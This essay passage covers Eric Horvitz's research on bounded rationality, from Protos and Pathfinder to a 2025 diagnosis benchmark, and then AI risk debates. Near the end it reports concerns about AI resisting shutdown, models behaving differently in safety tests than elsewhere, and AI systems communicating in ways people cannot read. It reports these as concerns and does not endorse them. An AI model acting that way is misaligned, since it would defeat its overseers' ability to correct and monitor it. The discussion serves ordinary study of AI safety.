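The size of the gains depends heavily on how harmful Horvitz assumed delay to be. In DxNet 1, which has by far the largest gain, the treatment for pneumonia loses half its value in under 90 seconds. Horvitz acknowledged that doctors usually have more time. He had exaggerated the stakes and the harm from delay because the available networks were too small to test the method fully. He thought such short time limits were more realistic for a machine that stabilises trauma patients automatically. The exaggeration favours Protos because delay lowers the full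 calculation's score. A faster computer would also shrink the gains. If each subproblem in ALARM 1 had taken half as long, the full calculation would have scored about 0.69, and Protos's advantage would have halved.

The scores also depend on the networks' probabilities and the chosen utilities being correct. They show that Protos could get most of the value of a network's answer in less time, but they are not evidence that patients would do better. Small changes to the utilities could greatly change the results. In another ALARM example, revising the utilities raised the best computing time from 112 to 232 seconds and reversed the recommended action. Horvitz wrote a companion program, Puma, that adjusted the utilities to a patient's age, heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen, but a physician still had to specify how.

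Protos also did not account for new information arriving while it computed. In a real intensive-care unit, another minute of computing may narrow the bounds, but a new blood-pressure reading may also arrive in that time. Horvitz proposed weighing the value of new information together with the value of further computing, but left that for later work.

### Advice that a pathologist can follow

A recommendation is of little use if the doctor cannot understand it. Gorry and others had complained that doctors found probabilistic reasoning alien. Horvitz treated this as another problem of limited resources, in this case the doctor's attention, so a simpler analysis might be more useful than the most precise one.

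He explored the idea in Pathfinder, a program that helped pathologists identify diseases from lymph-node tissue under a microscope. It covered about 60 diseases and up to 120 visible features. Many of the benign diseases look like malignant ones, and a mistake can lead to the wrong treatment. Horvitz, Heckerman and colleagues described an early version in *Diagnostic Strategies in the Hypothesis-Directed PATHFINDER System*. This version chose which questions to ask and explained why.

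The pathologist enters a few features of the tissue, and Pathfinder calculates the probability of each disease and suggests what to look for next. It chooses by value of information, which is how much an observation is expected to improve the decision, minus the cost of making the observation. The EVC is the same kind of calculation, applied to more computing instead of another look at the tissue. To provide the utilities, an expert pathologist imagined being the patient and rated the outcome of having one disease but being treated for another.

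Heckerman and Nathwani (1991) compared the accuracy of two versions of the program in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*. One version treated all features as independent once the disease was known, and the other used a belief network to represent the dependencies among them. They concluded that representing the dependencies was worth the cost. This result supports the case for belief networks over the simpler probabilistic programs of the 1960s, but the study did not test whether pathologists could follow the program's advice.

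To make the advice easier to follow, Horvitz let Pathfinder reason about groups of diseases. He cited psychological experiments in which people could keep only about seven items in mind at once. He had also noticed that pathologists already worked with groups. They might first separate benign from malignant diseases, then separate cancers that began in the lymph node from those that had spread there, and finally compare individual diseases. In one example, Pathfinder sorted 62 diseases into three groups: benign diseases with a probability of 60%, lymphomas with 38%, and cancers from elsewhere in the body with 1%. It could then recommend the observation that best distinguished the groups.

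No single way of grouping diseases suited everyone. The project's chief expert sorted them by the type of cell that was multiplying, while a trainee who was talented at lymph-node diagnosis sorted them by the overall pattern in the tissue. Pathfinder let users define their own groups and view the same case in several ways.

The choice of groups can change whether a finding seems to count for or against a diagnosis. In one case the leading candidate was a benign disease called florid reactive follicular hyperplasia. The program suggested checking the medullary sinuses, which are channels inside the lymph node. Open channels would be evidence against the leading disease when it is compared with all the others, but evidence for the benign group as a whole, which includes that disease. A pathologist who mainly needs to rule out cancer would find the second comparison more useful.

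Grouping can lead to a less informative choice of observation, because the one that best separates two broad groups may not be the best one under a detailed analysis. Horvitz expected this loss to be small and reported that the feature helped adapt the program to clinicians, but he did not measure its effect on their diagnoses. Pathfinder could calculate when further observations were no longer worthwhile, but it could not calculate which level of detail would be most useful, so the pathologist chose the level. Horvitz left it to future research to build a metareasoner that would weigh the clarity of a simpler analysis against the information it leaves out.

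## From limited computation to public arguments about AI

Protos could represent uncertainty only about things in its belief network. Suppose a severe allergic reaction causes a patient's low blood pressure, but a program's network includes only hypovolemia and heart failure as possible causes. The probabilities of those two conditions still add up to 100%. More computing narrows the bounds on each probability, so the program becomes more certain of a wrong diagnosis. The expected value of computation (EVC) doesn't reveal the error, because the program calculates it from the same network.

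An open world is a setting that contains situations a system's model does not represent. Horvitz made open worlds the theme of his term as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers. His presidential address, *Artificial Intelligence in the Open World* (2008), was about agents that can prosper despite "inescapable incompleteness in sensing, reasoning, and representation". His dissertation had dealt with incomplete reasoning, where the program runs out of time, but extra time does not fix an incomplete representation.

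Horvitz links the two problems in *A Moment in Time for AI* (2024), which describes the doctoral work as a way for systems with limited computing resources to perform well "amidst the complexity of the open world". That description fits the motive for the work better than it fits the experiments, because the test cases measured Protos's performance only against its own network.

### Finding a classifier's confident mistakes

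A classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats may learn to tell them apart by colour alone, and then label a white dog a cat with high confidence. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016), which Horvitz co-wrote, calls such confident errors unknown unknowns. The classifier's confidence scores are little help in finding them, so someone has to check its answers, which takes time and money.

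Their method starts with the cases that the classifier has confidently put in a class where false alarms are costly. It then works as follows:

1. It groups cases that have similar features and similar confidence scores, and attaches a short description to each group.
2. It picks one case from each group and asks a person for the true label.
3. After that, it keeps choosing the group with the highest score, which is the average utility of past checks there plus a bonus for groups it knows little about.

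The utility of a check is 1 if it exposes an error and 0 if not, minus a penalty for asking multiplied by a weight that the user sets. If the weighted penalty is 0.1, checking a case has an expected utility of 0.2 in a group with 30% errors and −0.05 in a group with 5% errors. Protos would stop computing at a negative value, but this method continues until it has made a fixed number of checks.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on image classification, sentiment analysis and distinguishing subjective from objective writing, using classifiers from decision trees to neural networks. They reported that both the grouping and the search helped to find errors. The method depends on errors clustering, as the white dogs do, and on the data having features that distinguish those clusters. Otherwise it can do no better than checking cases blindly. The paper explicitly connects its work to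 the open world by citing Horvitz's 2008 address, but the link between its utility function and his comprehensive value is an inference from their similar form.

*Computational Rationality*, a 2015 article in Science by Samuel Gershman, Horvitz and Joshua Tenenbaum, extended the early theory more directly and openly. They used the term for choosing the action with the highest expected utility after accounting for the time and other resources that computation uses, and proposed it as a common framework for studying minds, brains and machines. But an agent can allocate its computation perfectly and still lack the concepts it needs to understand its situation.

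### Charging a diagnostician for each test

Horvitz returned to medical diagnosis with a team at Microsoft. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into a diagnostic exercise. A doctor or an AI system sees two or three sentences about a patient and then asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the whole case file reveals a finding only when asked. If the published case lacks a test result, the model invents a plausible one, because replying "not available" would hint that the test was not relevant to the diagnosis. Another model grades the diagnosis.

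Each visit costs $300, and each test costs what a large American health system charged for it in 2023. The team also built a diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in which one language model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases with probabilities, and another picks the tests that best distinguish between them. Of the other three, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little, and one checks the work for errors.

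| Diagnostician | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3 | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO, set for accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, MAI-DxO maintained accuracy and cut the cost by more than two thirds. The comparison with doctors is less informative because they had to work without colleagues, reference books or search engines, on cases the journal had chosen for their difficulty. None of the patients was healthy, so the exercise cannot show how often a system would diagnose disease in healthy people. The prices are estimates and also stand in for other burdens, such as invasiveness and waiting time.

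Nori and colleagues said they charged for tests to discourage indiscriminate ordering, so connecting the charge to Pathfinder's value of information is again an inference. Pathfinder measured the harm of a wrong diagnosis and the cost of an observation on one scale. The 2025 study reports accuracy and dollars separately, and MAI-DxO commits to a diagnosis once its confidence is high enough. Raising accuracy from 79.9% to 85.5% costs another $4,787 per case, or about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. Whether that is worth paying depends on the harm wrong diagnoses would do, which the benchmark does not measure.

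### The 2009 panel and its critics

Horvitz's presidency of AAAI also led him to take a public position on the risks of AI. In 2008 he commissioned a panel on AI's long-term future, and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. AAAI's list of members included Gregory Cooper, who had proved that exact inference in belief networks is NP-hard, and Thomas Dean, who had described anytime algorithms. One of the panel's three groups considered whether people might lose control of AI, perhaps through an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. I. J. Good, whose type II rationality Horvitz had adopted, had speculated about such an explosion in 1965.

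Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel expressed "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. Its members still wanted more research on verifying how complex systems can behave, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion. The group on control also suggested telling the public that extreme outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

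Critics who took the extreme risks more seriously objected that they could find no justification for this comfort. The objection was fair, because Horvitz and Selman reported the scepticism without the reasoning behind it. The closest they came to explaining it was to remark that AI had advanced gracefully and, for many in the field, disappointingly slowly. They contrasted this with the 1975 meeting of molecular biologists, also at Asilomar in California, held soon after a moratorium on recombinant DNA research.

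Selman later gave a partial reply in slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*. He recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency because the warnings came from outside AI and seemed alarmist. Within five years a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. The panel's confidence therefore seems to have rested largely on the pace of progress, which a theory of reasoning with limited time does not predict.

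Horvitz wanted such assessments to continue, and in 2014 he persuaded Stanford to host the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, in which a new panel reports every five years. Loss of control was one of 18 topics in the framing memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Horvitz asked how it might happen and what could make it less likely. He suggested that studies might either show the feared outcomes to be infeasible or guide precautions. But he expected the harm from delays in using AI, including avoidable deaths, to continue to outweigh concerns about its influence.

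Horvitz had also counted the harm of waiting in his intensive-care work, but the memo does not mention that work, so this link is inferred. The memo's reasoning is also looser, because it gives no estimate for either side of the comparison. It does name decision theory, along with theorem proving and program verification, as a source of new methods for safe behaviour. One of its questions is whether a system could recognise that it does not know enough to act, and ask a person for help.

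### Bugs, attacks and misread instructions

Horvitz set out more detailed priorities with Thomas Dietterich, a member of the 2009 panel and by then AAAI's president, in Communications of the ACM's *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015). They wanted computer scientists to keep studying loss of control even if the risks seemed "very small and far in the future", but thought five nearer problems more important:

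- Software errors can cause deaths, and it is hard to guarantee that a system built by machine learning will behave properly in situations nobody foresaw.
- Attackers can corrupt a system's training data or the utilities it works with.
- A system can carry out an instruction too literally, like a self-driving car that goes at 125 mph because its passenger asked to reach the airport as quickly as possible.
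- People who take over suddenly from an automatic system may not understand the situation, as has happened to airline pilots.
- Automation may widen economic inequality.

For unforeseen situations, Dietterich and Horvitz proposed a "meta-level process" that monitors a system and intervenes if its behaviour departs from the designer's intentions. In Horvitz's earlier metareasoning, one process also supervised another, but it checked whether further computation was worth the delay. Their article cites later work by Horvitz on human-computer cooperation but nothing from the 1980s, so this connection is also an inference.

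Horvitz's early research bears on the argument against an intelligence explosion that he and Thomas Dietterich made in "Rise of Concerns about AI" (2015). They wrote that endless self-improvement conflicts with what computer scientists know about how computational complexity limits learning and reasoning, although self-design might still produce large jumps in ability. One such limit is that exact inference in belief networks is NP-hard, which Gregory Cooper proved. But Horvitz's results with bounded conditioning show how much a program can achieve without an exact answer. A system could far surpass people and still be unable to solve the hardest cases exactly, so these limits are weak evidence about how dangerous AI could become.

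A post on a discussion forum, now headed *(misleading title removed)*, accused the two of "downplaying AI existential risks". It quoted a version of the article that treated fears of a superintelligence threatening humanity's survival as fears about people giving a machine bad instructions. In the published text, they make a similar point about "many" such scenarios and call for safety measures if further study finds a significant risk. The charge fairly describes their priorities, but they did not dismiss the question. In a later talk for the research institute Data & Society, Horvitz discussed "runaway AI" alongside open-world failures, biased data, opaque reasoning and attacks.

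### From limits on machines to limits on people

In August 2022 Horvitz studied an early version of GPT-4 before its release. Its behaviour led him to ask for permission to share the confidential model with experts in other fields. In the 2024 essay, he contrasts the probabilistic systems of his doctoral years, which worked on "understandable and sound principles", with neural networks, whose detailed operation "remains a mystery". He explicitly uses his early work as a standard for judging present AI and calls for a bridge between the two, citing the 2015 Science article. He supports regulation as well as research. The risks he names include biosecurity, reliability and harm to human agency, but not loss of control.

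Horvitz was more pointed in June 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. At an AAAI meeting, he argued that regulation and reliability controls help the field advance and can even speed it up, The Guardian reported.

In 2026 Horvitz and Robert West, a computer scientist at the Swiss university EPFL, warned in an editorial in Science that time may be running out to keep AI understandable. *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (Pettersen, 2026) quotes their warning that people could come to depend on "systems that we can neither adequately understand nor effectively guide". They say that AI systems now design and tune one another in cycles too fast for people to follow, according to the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus (*A Microsoft is látja, hogy képtelenek vagyunk lépést tartani az AI-jal*, 2026). They also fear that networks of AI systems will develop ways of communicating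 that people cannot read, and that models will learn to give the expected answers in safety tests while behaving differently elsewhere. Horvitz and West want people to understand AI well enough to notice risks in time and keep control, without having to understand every parameter. They propose that any AI system that helps build others should explain its work in terms people can follow.

The editorial starts from the limits of people, a change of emphasis since 2015, when the argument against an intelligence explosion started from the limits of machines. Horvitz and West describe human guidance weakening unless people work to preserve it, which is more urgent than a risk that may be very small and far off. They do not predict that machines will seize control. Their concern fits the theory of bounded rationality, with people now as the reasoners who run out of time, but that reading is an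 inference.

### Russell's different conclusion

Stuart Russell, who developed bounded optimality into an exact theory, came to treat loss of control as a central problem for AI research. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argued that a capable machine pursuing a fixed objective has a reason to resist being switched off, since it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. The machine may also destroy something people value if its objective leaves that thing out. Russell proposes making the machine uncertain about what people want.

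Expected utility explains why a robot that is unsure about its plan might let its owner decide whether to proceed. Suppose a household robot assigns a 60% chance to its plan being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance to its being worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the owner knows which case applies and the robot lets her decide, she allows the plan only when it is good, which raises the expected value to 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. A robot that is certain its plan is good calculates no gain from asking. This is the value-of-information calculation from Pathfinder, with the owner's decision as the observation.

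Dietterich and Horvitz had described the same failure in their example of the speeding car and recommended that AI systems "ask for directions". The disagreement is over how likely the worst outcomes are and how much attention they deserve. The Guardian reported that, at the same June 2025 meeting, Russell asked why anyone would allow the release of a technology whose creators see a 10% to 30% chance that it will cause human extinction.

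Decision theory cannot settle this disagreement, because the probability of disaster is one of its inputs. Suppose a precaution does 100 units of harm and would certainly prevent a disaster that does a million. The precaution is then worth taking only if the chance of disaster is above one in 10,000. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million should refuse the precaution, and someone who puts it at one in a hundred should accept it. Horvitz was concerned about delaying useful medical AI, and counting that delay as a harm raises the threshold for precautions that slow the technology down. Research has a much smaller downside, which is why Dietterich and Horvitz could consistently support studying a risk that they might judge very small.
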